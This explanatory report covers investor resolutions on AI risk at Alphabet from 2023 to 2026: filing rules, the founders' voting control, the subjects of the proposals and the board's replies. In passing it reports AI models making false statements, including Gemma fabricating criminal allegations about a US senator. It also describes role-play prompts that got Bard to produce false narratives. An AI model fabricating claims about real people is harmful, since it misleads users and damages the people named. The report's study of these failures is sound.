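# Shareholder proposals on AI risk at Alphabet, 2023 to 2026

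## How a shareholder proposal reaches a vote at Alphabet

Alphabet is the parent company of Google, which develops the Gemini family of AI models. Each year its shareholders elect the directors, ratify the choice of auditor and vote on any other items on the ballot. Since 2023 these items have included resolutions from investors concerned about artificial intelligence. The investors have asked the company for reports on particular risks, studies by independent third parties, and clearer statements of which directors oversee the technology. The board has opposed all of these resolutions, and none has passed.

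A shareholder who files a proposal, or an organisation acting for one, is called the proponent. The proponent wants the proposal included in the proxy statement, the document that a company sends to shareholders before the meeting and that lists every ballot item. Few shareholders vote during the meeting itself. Most work from the list in the proxy statement and give a proxy beforehand, which authorises someone else to vote their shares as they direct. Rule 14a-8 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires a company to include any proposal that meets certain conditions. The rule "has long been a source of debate", according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Shareholder Proposal Rule* (2026), and in September 2026 the SEC proposed to abolish it. The SEC has not yet taken a final vote, so the rule still governs proposals for Alphabet's meeting in June 2027.

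### Why the proposals are only requests

Lawyers call a proposal that recommends or requests something "precatory". Alphabet's board could decline to publish an AI report even if every shareholder voted for such a proposal. The Congressional Research Service distinguishes precatory proposals from proposals to amend the company's bylaws, which can bind the company if they pass. Proponents make requests because state corporate law puts the board in charge of running the business. A proposal that ordered the directors to publish a report would infringe on that authority, and Rule 14a-8 lets a company exclude proposals that are improper under state law.

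Companies can still feel pressure to take a proposal seriously when only a minority supports it, as Attanayake (2026) points out in *SEC Move Would Make it Harder for Shareholders to Push Companies*. Some of the pressure comes from director elections, because large investors who see a board ignore a popular request can vote against the directors the next year. Alphabet's directors face election annually and need a majority, but the company's two founders hold most of the votes, so the threat is weaker than at most companies. The remaining pressure comes mostly from information and embarrassment, since a sizeable vote shows directors, in public, that shareholders are unhappy.

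There is some evidence that proposals change companies. In *Lobby Day*, a set of talking points against the SEC's plan, McRitchie (2026) cites the spread of "proxy access", the right of certain shareholders to list their own board candidates in the company's proxy statement, from 6 companies to about 800. He also cites research by Cuñat, Giné and Guadalupe that associates passing a governance proposal with a 1.3% abnormal return, meaning a rise in the share price beyond what the wider market would explain. Both findings concern corporate governance rules, and the second concerns proposals that passed, so they are weak evidence about the effect of requesting an AI report and losing the vote.

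### Filing

To put a proposal on AI risk on the ballot for June 2027, an investor must get the text to Alphabet's corporate secretary by 25 December 2026, according to the company's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026). The SEC rule sets the deadline 120 days before the anniversary of the last proxy statement, which Alphabet sent out on 24 April 2026. If Alphabet moves the meeting more than 30 days from 5 June, it must announce a new deadline.

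The investor needs surprisingly little stock. Haynes Boone's *SEC Adopts Amendments to Modernize Shareholder Proposal Rule* gives three ways to qualify:

- $2,000 of the company's securities, held for at least three years
- $15,000, held for at least two years
- $25,000, held for at least one year

The old rule was looser still, requiring only $2,000 held for one year. The securities must carry votes, according to Carpenter Wellington's *Shareholder Proposals in Proxy Statements*. One class of Alphabet shares carries none, so someone who owns only that class cannot file. Each shareholder may file one proposal a year, and the proposal and its supporting argument together may not exceed 500 words. That is tight for AI risk, because the proponent has to describe the problem, explain why it threatens the company and define the report that would help.

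The filing must also include dates when the proponent can meet the company, in person or by teleconference, between 10 and 30 days after submission, according to Schulte Roth & Zabel's summary of the rule amendments. For a proposal filed on the last day, that window is 4 to 24 January 2027. The company can use the meeting to offer something in return for withdrawal, and if the proponent accepts, the proposal is not put to a vote. Alphabet says it discusses shareholder proposals with investors during the year and shares their feedback with the board.

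### Exclusion, and the SEC's withdrawal

If the proponent doesn't withdraw the proposal, Alphabet can still try to exclude it from the proxy statement. It can do so if the proponent has broken a procedural condition, or on certain substantive grounds. These include proposals that deal with the company's ordinary business, that the company has already substantially carried out, or that repeat an earlier proposal that won too little support. The ordinary-business ground is open to much argument at Alphabet because the company builds AI into nearly everything it sells.

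According to Patomak's *A New Chapter for Shareholder Proposals*, a company that intends to exclude a proposal must notify both the SEC and the proponent at least 80 days before it files its proxy materials. With a filing date of 24 April, the notice would be due by 3 February. Until late 2025, companies usually also asked SEC staff for a "no-action letter", a statement that the staff would not recommend enforcement if the company left the proposal out. This gave proponents a neutral review of the exclusion without having to pay for it. The letters were not binding, but the Congressional Research Service writes that they played a key part in determining which proposals came to a vote.

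The SEC's staff stopped reviewing exclusion requests in two steps, according to the *Updated Statement Regarding the Division of Corporation Finance's Role* (2026). On 17 November 2025 they announced that, for the season then under way, they would stop answering requests except those arguing that a proposal was improper under state law. A company with any other ground could still get a letter saying the staff did not object if it declared, without qualification, that it had a reasonable basis to exclude the proposal. The staff relied on that declaration alone. On 14 August 2026 they ended both the exception and the letters of non-objection until further notice. Companies must still file their notices with the SEC, but the staff will not respond.

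The SEC staff received no requests under the state-law exception all season. The exception had looked important because the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, signalled in October 2025 that the agency might depart from its long-standing treatment of precatory (non-binding) proposals. A ruling that such proposals were improper under state law would have threatened nearly every AI proposal at Alphabet.

The SEC cited a long government shutdown and a backlog of filings as reasons for the wider withdrawal. An association of pension funds and other investors replied in *Letter to the SEC Regarding Rule 14a-8 Proposals* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) that the change could diminish an important shareholder right. The effect varied by company. Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) counted one exclusion notice from Alphabet in 2026, the same as in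 2025. Amazon filed seven, down from twelve, but none of the seven proposals reached the ballot. In 2025 the SEC staff had agreed with Amazon on only five of the twelve, proponents had withdrawn three, and four had gone to a vote over the company's objection.

Meta, whose founder also controls the vote, filed no notices in 2026. Three companies are too few to prove anything, but the pattern makes sense because a board that knows it will win the vote has less reason to keep a proposal off the ballot.

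### From the proxy statement to the meeting

A proposal that survives goes into the proxy statement, along with a statement from the board explaining why it recommends voting against it. The 500-word limit on proposals does not apply to the board's statement. Ten of the fourteen items on Alphabet's 2026 ballot came from shareholders, and the board recommended voting against all ten. Shareholders then had six weeks, from 24 April to the meeting on 5 June, to decide how to vote.

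Funds own much of Alphabet's voting stock that insiders don't hold. Asset managers such as BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street run index funds and other pooled investments, and they generally vote the funds' shares. A large manager faces thousands of ballot items every spring, so many institutions buy research from proxy advisers, firms that study each item and recommend how to vote. Cooley (2022) names ISS and Glass Lewis as examples. The advisers have no votes and their clients can ignore them, but a proponent with only 500 words and a small budget has good reason to want their recommendation.

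Proponents can also appeal directly to other shareholders through an exempt solicitation, a public letter that urges them to vote a certain way without asking for their proxies. SEC rules require a sender who owns more than $5 million of the stock to file a notice, with the letter attached, on EDGAR, the SEC's public database. For years smaller investors filed these notices voluntarily because institutions and advisers would look for their arguments there.

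That ended on 23 January 2026, when the SEC's staff revised its guidance, *Proxy Rules and Schedules 14A/14C* (2025), to say that it would object to voluntary filings. The staff wrote that the vast majority of notices now came from people with holdings below the $5 million threshold, apparently to generate publicity. Goodwin's *SEC Staff Reverses Position on Voluntary Notices of Exempt Solicitation* (2026) observes that the withdrawal of November 2025 had led people to expect more use of these notices, so the change came just as more proponents might have started filing them. *SEC Bars Use of Exempt Solicitations for Most Shareholders* (2026), from As You Sow, which files proposals itself, called the change a significant setback for "shareholder democracy". Small holders can still write to other shareholders and publish what they write. But a holder who can put a proposal on the ballot with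 $2,000 of stock now needs more than $5 million to file the longer argument for it on EDGAR.

Someone has to present the proposal at the meeting, which Alphabet holds online. Most votes have been cast by then. The company announces preliminary results that day and reports the final count to the SEC within four business days on Form 8-K, a form for significant company news.

### Who holds the votes

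Alphabet has three classes of shares. Each Class A share carries one vote, each Class B share carries ten, and Class C shares carry none. Insiders hold nearly all Class B shares. The company fixed the list of eligible voters on the record date, 6 April 2026, and its proxy statement gives the number of shares in each class on that day.

| Class | Shares | Votes per share | Total votes | Share of all votes |
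|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.82 billion | 1 | 5.82 billion | 41.1% |
| B | 835.8 million | 10 | 8.36 billion | 58.9% |
| C | 5.46 billion | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Class B makes up about 7% of Alphabet's shares but has well over half the votes. If every Class A share backed a proposal and every Class B share opposed it, the proposal would get 41.1% of the vote and fail.

Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who founded Google and still sit on the board, together held 52.9% of the votes at the time of the 2026 meeting, according to Glass Lewis, but less than 20% of the company's economic value. No proposal can pass if both of them vote against it.

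To pass, a proposal needs votes in favour from a majority of the voting power that is present at the meeting, or represented there by proxy, and entitled to vote on it. An abstention counts as present, so it has the same effect as a vote against. If there are 100 votes at the meeting, with 48 for, 42 against and 10 abstaining, the proposal fails despite having more votes for than against, because 48 is not a majority of 100. The percentage that people usually quote as a proposal's support leaves out abstentions, so in this example it would be 48 out of 90, or 53%.

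Many shareholders own their stock through a broker, who may not vote on a shareholder proposal without the customer's instructions. If the customer gives none, the result is a "broker non-vote", which does not affect the outcome. But if a shareholder signs the proxy card and leaves the boxes blank, Alphabet votes those shares as the board recommends.

### The plan to abolish the rule

On 16 September 2026 the SEC (2026) proposed to rescind Rule 14a-8. It argues mainly that the rule exceeds the powers Congress gave the agency and intrudes on state law. It adds that many of the rule's original justifications have not held up, and that a federal rule may have discouraged states from writing their own. According to WilmerHale's *SEC Proposes Rescission of Shareholder Proposal Rule and Other Proxy Modernization Amendments* (2026), if the rule is rescinded, state law would decide whether a company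 has to print a proposal, or the company's governing documents would where state law allows. A separate SEC proposal issued the same day would end notices of exempt solicitation for everyone, including the large holders who must file them now.

McRitchie objects that boards can often change bylaws without asking shareholders. He also complains that the SEC quantified the savings, at about $39.6 million a year or roughly $49,000 per proposal, but not the benefits. That is a fair criticism of the arithmetic, but the legal argument does not depend on the benefits.

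If Rule 14a-8 were rescinded, shareholders could still bring business to the meeting under Alphabet's bylaws. Their proposal would not need a place in the proxy statement, but they would have to give notice in a set period, which for 2027 runs from 5 February to 7 March. Winning votes this way is difficult because the proponent has to send out proxy materials at its own expense. Under the current Rule 14a-4(c), a proponent who gives proper notice and solicits enough shareholders can at least stop the company from using the proxies it has collected to vote against the proposal. The SEC also wants to change this rule, so that the company could vote those proxies as it saw fit if its proxy statement briefly described the proposal and said how the company would vote, and if the proxy card had a box for shareholders who wished to withhold that authority. Shareholders who overlooked the box would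 in effect vote with management. The SEC concedes in *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026) that proposals made outside Rule 14a-8 may become more frequent once that rule is gone.

Alphabet's founders would decide the outcome either way, so the vote count is most of what an AI proposal there can realistically produce. That count would become a less reliable measure of shareholders' views, because a vote against might mean only that a shareholder had missed a box.

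Comments on the plan closed on 20 November, and McRitchie thinks a final vote could come before the 2027 season. Experts told Webb and Gambetta (2026), in *SEC shareholder proposal changes*, that litigation could challenge the rescission and pause it. For now, a proponent who disputes an exclusion can only go to court, according to Fenwick's *SEC to Discontinue Responding to Rule 14a-8 No-Action Requests* (2026), and a lawsuit costs far more than the stock needed to file a proposal. Companies face largely the same risks from excluding a proposal as in 2026, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SEC Completes Its Exit from Rule 14a-8 Review*. Investors who want an AI proposal on Alphabet's next ballot must file by 25 December without knowing whether Rule 14a-8 will still exist in April.

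## What the investors have asked for, and their reasons

Investors have put proposals about AI to each of Alphabet's last four annual meetings. They have not asked Alphabet in any of these proposals to delay a model or withdraw a product.

| Subject | Meetings | Request |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted advertising | 2023, 2024, 2025 | Independent human rights impact assessment |
| Algorithms | 2023 | Fuller disclosure |
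| Board oversight | 2023, 2024, 2026 | Committee review, then changes to a committee charter |
| Misinformation | 2024, 2026 | Annual report, then a third-party assessment |
| Training data | 2025, 2026 | Annual report |
| Political and religious bias | 2025 | Report |
| Water and energy for AI | 2026 | Two separate reports |

### Misinformation

Generative AI, which creates text, images or video on request, can produce false content by mistake, and people can also use it to spread misinformation deliberately. The 2024 proposal asked the board for a report within a year of the meeting, with annual updates. The report would assess the risks that AI-generated misinformation posed to Alphabet's operations and finances and to public welfare, describe the company's remedies, and explain how Alphabet would measure whether they worked.

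Arjuna Capital, the Massachusetts investment firm that was the lead filer, made its case in its *Notice of Exempt Solicitation* (2024). Two campaigning organisations, Open MIC and Ekō, co-filed, according to Open MIC's *Shareholders Prepare to Vote on Handling of Generative AI* (2024). Arjuna argues that Alphabet rushed its products out despite warnings from its own staff. In March 2023 Alphabet released Bard, the chatbot that preceded Gemini, even though two employees who reviewed AI products had recommended against the release that month because they thought Bard could make inaccurate and dangerous statements.

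Arjuna also cites the losses in market value that followed Alphabet's AI mistakes. A demonstration of Bard credited the wrong telescope with the first photographs of planets outside the solar system, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value. In February 2024 Gemini generated images of racially diverse Nazis, and Arjuna attributes a further $96 billion loss to that launch. These are the most concrete figures in the case for financial harm, but a sudden fall in the share price reflects investors' immediate reaction, and the price may recover.

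Researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, asked the chatbot Bard to role-play and got false narratives on 78% of the topics they tested. So a determined user could get falsehoods from Bard, but the test didn't measure how often ordinary users encountered them.

On legal risk, Arjuna points to Section 230, the US law that protects websites from liability for what other people post. It says many legal experts doubt that the law covers statements that a company's own model generates. It also says the EU's AI Act will require Alphabet to evaluate its models, label AI-generated content and report serious failures.

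Alphabet mainly answered that it already had AI principles and policies. Open MIC, the proposal's co-filer, replies in its *Notice of Exempt Solicitation* (2024) that commitments alone cannot confirm that a company is managing a technology responsibly. It accepts that Alphabet has built guardrails, but says investors cannot judge how effective they are without seeing the company's measurements. I think this is the best argument for the proposal, because a list of policies doesn't show what results they produce.

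Vancity Investment Management, a Vancouver firm, returned to the subject in 2026 with Open MIC's support. By then Google's AI Overviews, which summarize search results, had two billion monthly users, and Vancity noted that many relied on the summaries instead of clicking through to the source. Vancity cited tests by the ratings company NewsGuard, several lawsuits, and Google's removal of its Gemma model from one platform after a US senator said it had fabricated criminal allegations about her. According to Open MIC's *AI and Misinformation* (2026), the filers also fear "epistemic collapse", when people can no longer tell what is true or authentic.

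Vancity's request differs from Arjuna's in three ways. Vancity wants an outside party to do the assessment, which addresses the concern that Alphabet would be evaluating itself. It wants a single assessment, with no annual update. It also asks what more Alphabet could do against false information, whereas Arjuna asked about the risks and whether existing remedies work. Alphabet could therefore satisfy Vancity with a good list of new measures, without disclosing how often Gemini gets things wrong. Investors would have learned more about performance from Arjuna's version, provided they trusted Alphabet's own account.

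### Targeted advertising and human rights

Advertising brought in more than 75% of Alphabet's revenue in 2023, and algorithms decide who sees which advertisements. The Shareholder Association for Research and Education (SHARE), a Canadian organisation that files proposals on behalf of pension funds, wants an independent third party to study how this targeting affects people's rights. SHARE and its partners asked for this study, called a human rights impact assessment, in 2023, 2024 and 2025.

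Alphabet's *Notice of 2025 Annual Meeting of Stockholders and Proxy Statement* (2025) contains the latest version, which SHARE filed for the United Church of Canada Pension Plan. The proposal asked Alphabet to publish, by 1 June 2026, an assessment of the "actual and potential human rights impacts" of its AI-driven targeted advertising. The proponents worry about discrimination and privacy. An algorithm that learned to show a job advertisement mostly to men, for example, could exclude women even if the advertiser never asked for that. Google's system also relied on third-party cookies, small files that let companies track people across websites.

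The proponents argue that regulation could harm Alphabet. In 2023 they warned that legislation in Europe and the United States might severely restrict or even ban targeted advertising, according to the Investor Alliance for Human Rights (2023), a network of investors. Later versions of the proposal cited the EU's Digital Services Act, and the 2025 version added the AI Act. Alphabet earns most of its money from targeted advertising, so it has a lot to lose if regulators decide the practice is harmful. The proponents want the company to find the problems before regulators do.

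In 2019 Google published a summary of a third-party assessment of an algorithm for recognising celebrities' faces, and SHARE says an advertising system that affects billions of people deserves the same scrutiny. The precedent shows that Google has been willing to commission this kind of study, although the advertising system would be a far bigger subject.

The proponents began to describe Google's advertising as AI-driven in 2024, but their concern hardly changed. The Investor Alliance for Human Rights' *Report on Human Rights Impact of AI Driven Advertising Practices* (2024) repeats the 2023 complaint that Google had not explained how its human rights commitments applied to its "dominant source of revenue". The 2023 proposal's title did not mention AI, so a count of AI proposals based on titles would miss it.

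In 2025, Zevin Asset Management asked for an independent report on how Alphabet checks whether customers' use of its products for surveillance, censorship or military purposes contributes to human rights abuses in conflict zones and other high-risk areas. Zevin mentions AI only in its supporting argument, where it cites reports that Project Nimbus, a cloud-computing contract with the Israeli government, supported facial recognition and AI-assisted targeting.

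### Algorithms and board oversight

Trillium Asset Management, a Boston firm, made the broadest request for information in 2023. It asked Alphabet to "go above and beyond its existing disclosures" about its algorithms, according to *Improving Algorithmic Systems Disclosures at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, a page from PRI, an international network of investors. Trillium suggested disclosing error rates, how the algorithms target advertisements, and how they affect users' speech, but left the choice to management. This makes it hard to accuse Trillium of micromanaging, but it also means Alphabet could have complied by publishing very little.

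Trillium Asset Management's *Alphabet Inc* (2023) draws its reasons largely from bills that members of Congress introduced in 2021 and from the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which called for independent evaluators to check algorithms for discrimination. Trillium feared discriminatory results in education, employment, medicine and criminal justice as well as online.

Another proposal that year asked for a review of the board's Audit and Compliance Committee, which oversaw the company's major risks. The proposal addressed issues well beyond AI, including data privacy and content management, according to ICCR (2023), a coalition of faith-based and other investors. Access Now (2023), a digital rights group, supported the proposal because it thought the committee had let problems persist while Alphabet spent millions of dollars on privacy litigation.

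In 2024 Trillium asked Alphabet to amend the same committee's charter, which states what the committee must oversee. The proposal, in Alphabet's proxy statement (2024), would have made the committee responsible for overseeing Alphabet's AI activities and ensuring that management fully implemented the company's AI Principles. These principles are a 2018 list of commitments that includes testing for safety and avoiding unfair bias. Two communities of Benedictine sisters were among the co-filers.

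Trillium Asset Management saw signs that Alphabet's principles were not working. When Google connected Bard to users' email and documents in 2023, it warned them not to send anything they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. In its *Notice of Exempt Solicitation* (2024), Trillium says it worries that Alphabet puts market demands above its principles. Trillium also notes that the charter already named privacy, security and human rights, and that Microsoft had explicitly assigned "responsible artificial intelligence" to one of its board committees.

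An explicit duty in the charter would make clear which directors are responsible for overseeing AI. Trillium writes that this could help shareholders hold them accountable through votes, discussions with the company and lawsuits. It also suggests that the board may have opposed the change to limit its own liability, but offers no direct evidence. Because the founders control director elections, shareholders would have to rely mostly on discussions and lawsuits. A director with a written duty to oversee AI would find it harder to argue in court that someone else was responsible.

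SHARE brought the idea back in 2026, again for the United Church of Canada's pension plan. Alphabet had removed civil and human rights from its committee charters the previous October, and SHARE argued that this left a gap just as the company was spending more than $75 billion a year on capital projects to advance AI. It named Microsoft, eBay, Cisco and Comcast as companies that had assigned AI oversight to a committee. It also cited the recent settlement of a lawsuit that shareholders had brought on Alphabet's behalf as a sign of what weak governance can cost.

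SHARE's proposal was worded more modestly than Trillium's. The Audit Committee would oversee responsible AI development and AI risks that might affect human rights, and would discuss significant matters with the full board, but would not have to guarantee that management had carried out every principle. A part-time committee of outside directors could realistically do this. It is much less clear that one could "ensure" what Trillium wanted.

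### Conservative and faith-based filers

The National Legal and Policy Center (NLPC), a conservative group, filed proposals in 2025 and 2026 about the data that Alphabet uses to build AI. It argues that developers may run short of good material on the public internet and then turn to personal information, copyrighted works or confidential business information that users have typed in. It asked for an annual report on the risks of unethical or improper data use, the steps Alphabet takes against them, and how the company measures whether the steps work.

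NLPC's request is almost the same as Arjuna's from 2024, but on a different subject. Both investors ask about risks to "public welfare" as well as to the company, and whether the safeguards are effective. In its footnotes, NLPC even cites *The New Republic*, a left-leaning magazine, on the troubles of Google's AI ethics team.

NLPC says that misuse of data would expose Alphabet to lawsuits, action by regulators and a loss of customers' trust. Most of its evidence is about older kinds of data collection and gives a reason to distrust Alphabet with data in general. It cites Google's settlement of a lawsuit over tracking people who browsed in "private" mode, Google's decision to keep third-party cookies in Chrome, and its ties to US intelligence agencies. Of NLPC's main examples, only an Irish regulator's inquiry directly concerns an AI model.

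Inspire Investing, a faith-based investment firm, disagrees sharply with the other filers. In 2025 it asked how the board oversees the risk that generative AI will discriminate against religious or political views, and whether such bias could affect people's civil rights. Inspire believes companies use vague rules on misinformation and hate speech to suppress legitimate opinions about abortion, COVID-19, and other subjects. It complained that the loudest voices were calling for more censorship, and noted that Alphabet shareholders had asked for a report on misinformation the year before.

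Inspire and its opponents use some of the same evidence. Arjuna's letter cites Gemini's pictures of racially diverse Nazis as misinformation, Trillium cites them as a failure of oversight, and Inspire blames them on heavy-handed censorship. All three could reasonably want to know how Google tested the model before release. Like Trillium, Inspire also appeals to the AI Principles, quoting the promise to avoid "unfair bias".

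Alphabet could publish both reports without contradicting itself, but the two investors' aims conflict once it has to act on the findings. Vancity's proposal mentions methods to "detect and eliminate false information", and Inspire thinks such efforts are already silencing people. Making a model refuse more often to repeat disputed claims would please Vancity and alarm Inspire.

The filers disagree mainly about which harms matter and whether a company should consider damage that does not affect its own finances. Religion does not explain the split, since Catholic sisters and a Protestant church's pension plan have filed alongside the asset managers that want more oversight of AI harms.

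### Harm to the rest of the portfolio

Most of the arguments so far are that AI failures will cost Alphabet money. Several filers add that Alphabet's shareholders could lose money even if the company profits.

Suppose a pension fund owns 0.1% of every large company. Alphabet releases a product too early and earns an extra $1 billion, but the product helps fraudsters and misleads markets, which costs the other companies $3 billion. The fund gains $1 million from its Alphabet shares and loses $3 million on its other shares. Selling Alphabet wouldn't help, because the fund would still own the companies that bear the cost. An investor in this position has a financial reason to want Alphabet to give up the extra profit.

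Arjuna Capital applies this reasoning to misinformation, claiming that the value of a diversified portfolio rises and falls with GDP. Trillium made a milder version of the argument for its 2024 charter amendment, saying that diversified shareholders may feel the side effects of Alphabet's AI across their investments. It returned to the argument in 2026, asking how Alphabet would meet its climate commitments given the energy demand of AI data centres. Alphabet's total emissions in 2024 were 51% above their 2019 level, and Trillium warned that climate change could erase trillions of dollars from global GDP by 2050.

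The logic is sound, but applying it requires estimates of the losses. Trillium has an order-of-magnitude estimate for climate damage, but neither Arjuna nor Trillium estimates what AI misinformation or poor AI governance costs the rest of the economy, so an investor can't tell whether the loss exceeds Alphabet's gain. The same reasoning applies to benefits. If Google's AI makes thousands of other companies more productive, a diversified investor might want Alphabet to move faster on AI than its own profits would justify.

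A further difficulty at Alphabet is that the founders, whose votes decide the outcome, have very large stakes in this one company. They therefore have less reason than a pension fund to care about losses elsewhere.

Inspire took a much narrower view of what investors should care about in its 2026 proposal on water. Data centres need water for cooling, and Alphabet reported that 72% of the fresh water it withdrew in 2024 came from sources at low risk of depletion or scarcity. Inspire asked Alphabet to report on how its water policies serve its duty to maximise long-term shareholder value, and to avoid "non-fiduciary metrics". Inspire called the side effects of AI a growing concern for investors, but it wanted Alphabet to measure the risks that could interrupt its business or raise its costs. Trillium and Inspire were both worried about the resources AI consumes, but a report that satisfied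 Inspire could leave out the damage Trillium cares about most.

### Loss of control and catastrophic misuse

No proposal that reached a vote at Alphabet between 2023 and 2026 asked about loss of control or catastrophic misuse. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its developers' wishes and they cannot stop it. An example of catastrophic misuse is someone using a model to help build a biological weapon. Zevin's proposal on conflict zones comes closest to catastrophic misuse, but it concerns surveillance, censorship and military use by Alphabet's customers.

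The filers knew about these fears. Arjuna's letter quotes the 2023 statement in which hundreds of academics and industry leaders called for reducing "the risk of extinction from AI". It also cites that year's open letter urging laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems. Arjuna uses both as evidence that Alphabet ignored expert warnings, but the report it requests is about misinformation.

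Open MIC takes a different approach. It cites the researchers Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, who regard artificial general intelligence, a system that could handle almost any task, as "unscoped and thus unsafe". They mean that nobody can define normal operating conditions for such a system, so nobody can test it properly. Open MIC uses this argument to call for narrower tools and less waste, though it could also have used it to ask how Alphabet would keep a very general system under control.

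The 500-word limit on proposals probably helps explain why they omit catastrophic risk. Filers can cite a news story, a lawsuit or a fall in the share price when a chatbot makes a false statement, but they have no such evidence for a catastrophe that hasn't happened. Many filers also came to AI from earlier campaigns on privacy, discrimination and corporate governance.

The diversified-investor argument is strongest for a catastrophe, because it would damage nearly everything a pension fund owns and the fund could not avoid the losses by selling Alphabet. Trillium's 2024 amendment would have covered catastrophes indirectly, by making a committee responsible for all of Alphabet's AI activities, including the most dangerous ones. SHARE's 2026 version is less clear, since it refers to AI risks that may affect human rights. A disaster that killed many people would qualify, but a committee that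 read its charter with privacy and discrimination in mind might never consider one.

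## The board's reasons for opposing, and the evidence on the disputed points

Alphabet's board repeated the same arguments against the AI proposals from 2023 to 2026. It said that the company already publishes what the investors want to know, that the full board oversees AI, that broad committee charters work better than specific ones, and that custom reports waste resources.

### The board's case

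The argument about existing disclosure has merit. Google reports every year on how it applies its AI Principles, and it issues model cards, which are short documents on a model's intended uses, test results and limitations. In the EU it files risk assessments under the Digital Services Act and reports on its work against disinformation. Readers can learn a lot about Google's procedures from these documents, and a further report written to one investor's specification would repeat much of them. In 2026 Alphabet called such "bespoke" reports duplicative and an ineffective use of its resources.

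The board's argument is strongest on water, because Alphabet already publishes water figures for each data centre location. Inspire took the main number in its proposal from one of Alphabet's reports. The main thing missing was an estimate of what water shortages could cost.

Nearly everything Alphabet sells uses AI, so the board wants all ten directors to oversee it. They include Google's founders, its chief executive and a former president of Stanford University, and few boards know the technology as well. If one committee were in charge of AI, the other directors might assume that someone else was dealing with it. A committee with a broad charter, covering "legal" and "reputational" risks, can also take up a new kind of AI product without an amendment.

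When Trillium asked for more information about algorithms, Alphabet (2023) also objected that details could help people manipulate search rankings or get around Google's protections, and could expose trade secrets. The board preferred to explain what an algorithm is for and how it works in general terms. These risks are a good reason to keep a ranking formula secret, but a spammer would learn much less from an error rate, which was one of the things Trillium suggested publishing. The board has used the secrecy argument less in its later statements on AI proposals, perhaps because those proposals let Alphabet leave out proprietary information.

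The arguments stayed much the same, but the facts that the board cited for them changed.

| Year | Who oversees these risks | Human rights | AI Principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Audit Committee has "primary responsibility" | In the Audit Committee's charter | Commit Google to beneficial, accountable AI |
| 2024 | Full board and Audit Committee | In the Audit Committee's charter | Include uses that Google will not pursue |
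| 2025 | Audit Committee, for human rights and related risks | Audit Committee, with no claim that the charter codifies it | "Recently updated" |
| 2026 | Full board, helped by three committees | One of many areas that AI may affect | "Continue to guide" the company |

The board also softened some of its promises. In 2025 it described governing training data "to ensure compliance with" Google's ethical standards, and in 2026 it changed that phrase to "in line with". In 2024 it reported on work "to ensure that" Google develops AI responsibly, but by 2026 it had dropped those words. Lawyers probably prefer the newer wording because a company that promises to ensure something is easier to sue when it fails, but the change also gives shareholders less to rely on.

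### Whether the existing reports are enough

Arjuna's proposal on misinformation and NLPC's on training data both asked how Alphabet measures whether its safeguards work. The board gave its fullest answer in 2026, in its reply to Vancity. It cited the Responsible AI Progress Report of February 2026, which covers how Google governs, maps, measures and manages AI risk. Google's Content Adversarial Red Team, which attacks the company's own models to find their weaknesses, completed more than 350 exercises in 2025. Google also uses software filters to block outputs that break its policies and puts an invisible watermark called SynthID in AI-generated content.

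The number of exercises measures effort. An investor would also want to know how many of them got past the safeguards and whether that share fell after Google made repairs, but the board gives neither figure in its statement. The board comes closer to measuring results when it cites the FACTS Leaderboard, a set of tests published in November 2025 that scores how accurately language models state facts. Investors can follow such a score over time, but a model's score on a fixed test doesn't measure how often AI Overviews misleads its users.

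Alphabet has published that kind of figure for YouTube, which estimates the percentage of views that go to videos breaking its rules. Alphabet cited this "Violative View Rate" in 2023 as an example of its openness. A similar rate for false statements in AI Overviews would give Arjuna much of what it asked for, but the board has not offered one in any of its replies on AI misinformation.

In 2023 the board cited a report of nearly 200 pages filed under the EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation. The report covered July to September 2022, before Google had released Bard. The board has since cited later filings under the same code, but it has not identified any result in them that shows how well Google's AI safeguards work.

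On training data, the board describes an "auditable" internal system that records where the data for each AI model came from and how Google used it. This is close to the information NLPC wants, but shareholders cannot see it. Alphabet's *2025 Proxy Statement* (2025) and its 2026 successor describe the system in nearly identical words and give no findings from it. The board also points out that website publishers can opt out of having Google train its AI on their pages, but this does little for someone worried about personal information that Google already holds.

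The board gave a more specific answer to SHARE's proposals on targeted advertising. In the United States and Canada, Google bars advertisers of jobs, housing and credit from targeting or excluding people by gender, age, parental status, marital status or zip code. These rules stop deliberate exclusion but not exclusion that an algorithm learns by itself, which an independent assessment could look for.

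In its 2023 reply on advertising, the board also relied heavily on Privacy Sandbox, a Google project to make advertisers less dependent on third-party cookies. Google later decided to keep those cookies in Chrome, and by 2025 the board no longer named the project in its reply to SHARE.

The board has been inconsistent about outside review. In 2023 it argued that an outside review of the Audit Committee might distract directors, especially if the reviewers did not know the company. In 2026 it told shareholders that Vancity's proposed third-party assessment was unnecessary, citing Google's partnerships with independent evaluators such as Apollo Research. So Alphabet accepts that outsiders can usefully test its models. Vancity's assessment would also have produced a summary for shareholders.

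The AI Principles are the weakest part of the board's case. In Alphabet's *2024 Proxy Statement* (2024), the board answered Arjuna partly by citing the principles' list of applications that Google would not pursue, including technologies likely to cause overall harm. Google dropped that commitment in February 2025, eight months after the vote. According to SHARE's April 2026 letter to shareholders, the commitment had covered weapons and surveillance. In its 2025 statement, the board instead said that Google develops AI where the likely benefits "substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks". It is much harder for outsiders to check how Google weighs benefits against risks than whether it is keeping to a flat prohibition.

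In 2026 the board wrote that the principles, first published in 2018, still guided the company. In its replies to SHARE and Vancity, the board did not mention that the principles had been revised. SHARE complains that shareholders cannot tell whether the board knew about the change. Trillium's 2024 charter amendment would not have prevented the revision, because a committee required to carry out the principles would have had to carry out the new ones.

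### Which directors are responsible for AI

The dispute over committee charters began before generative AI. An earlier group of investors asked for a board committee on human rights risk. According to ICCR's *Human Rights Risk Committee of the Board*, the Audit Committee at the time oversaw operational infrastructure, including data privacy, and the investors thought this "patchwork" of oversight left gaps. The board amended the charter in 2020. Alphabet (2021) told shareholders that the renamed Audit and Compliance Committee now had more oversight of civil and human rights, competition and sustainability.

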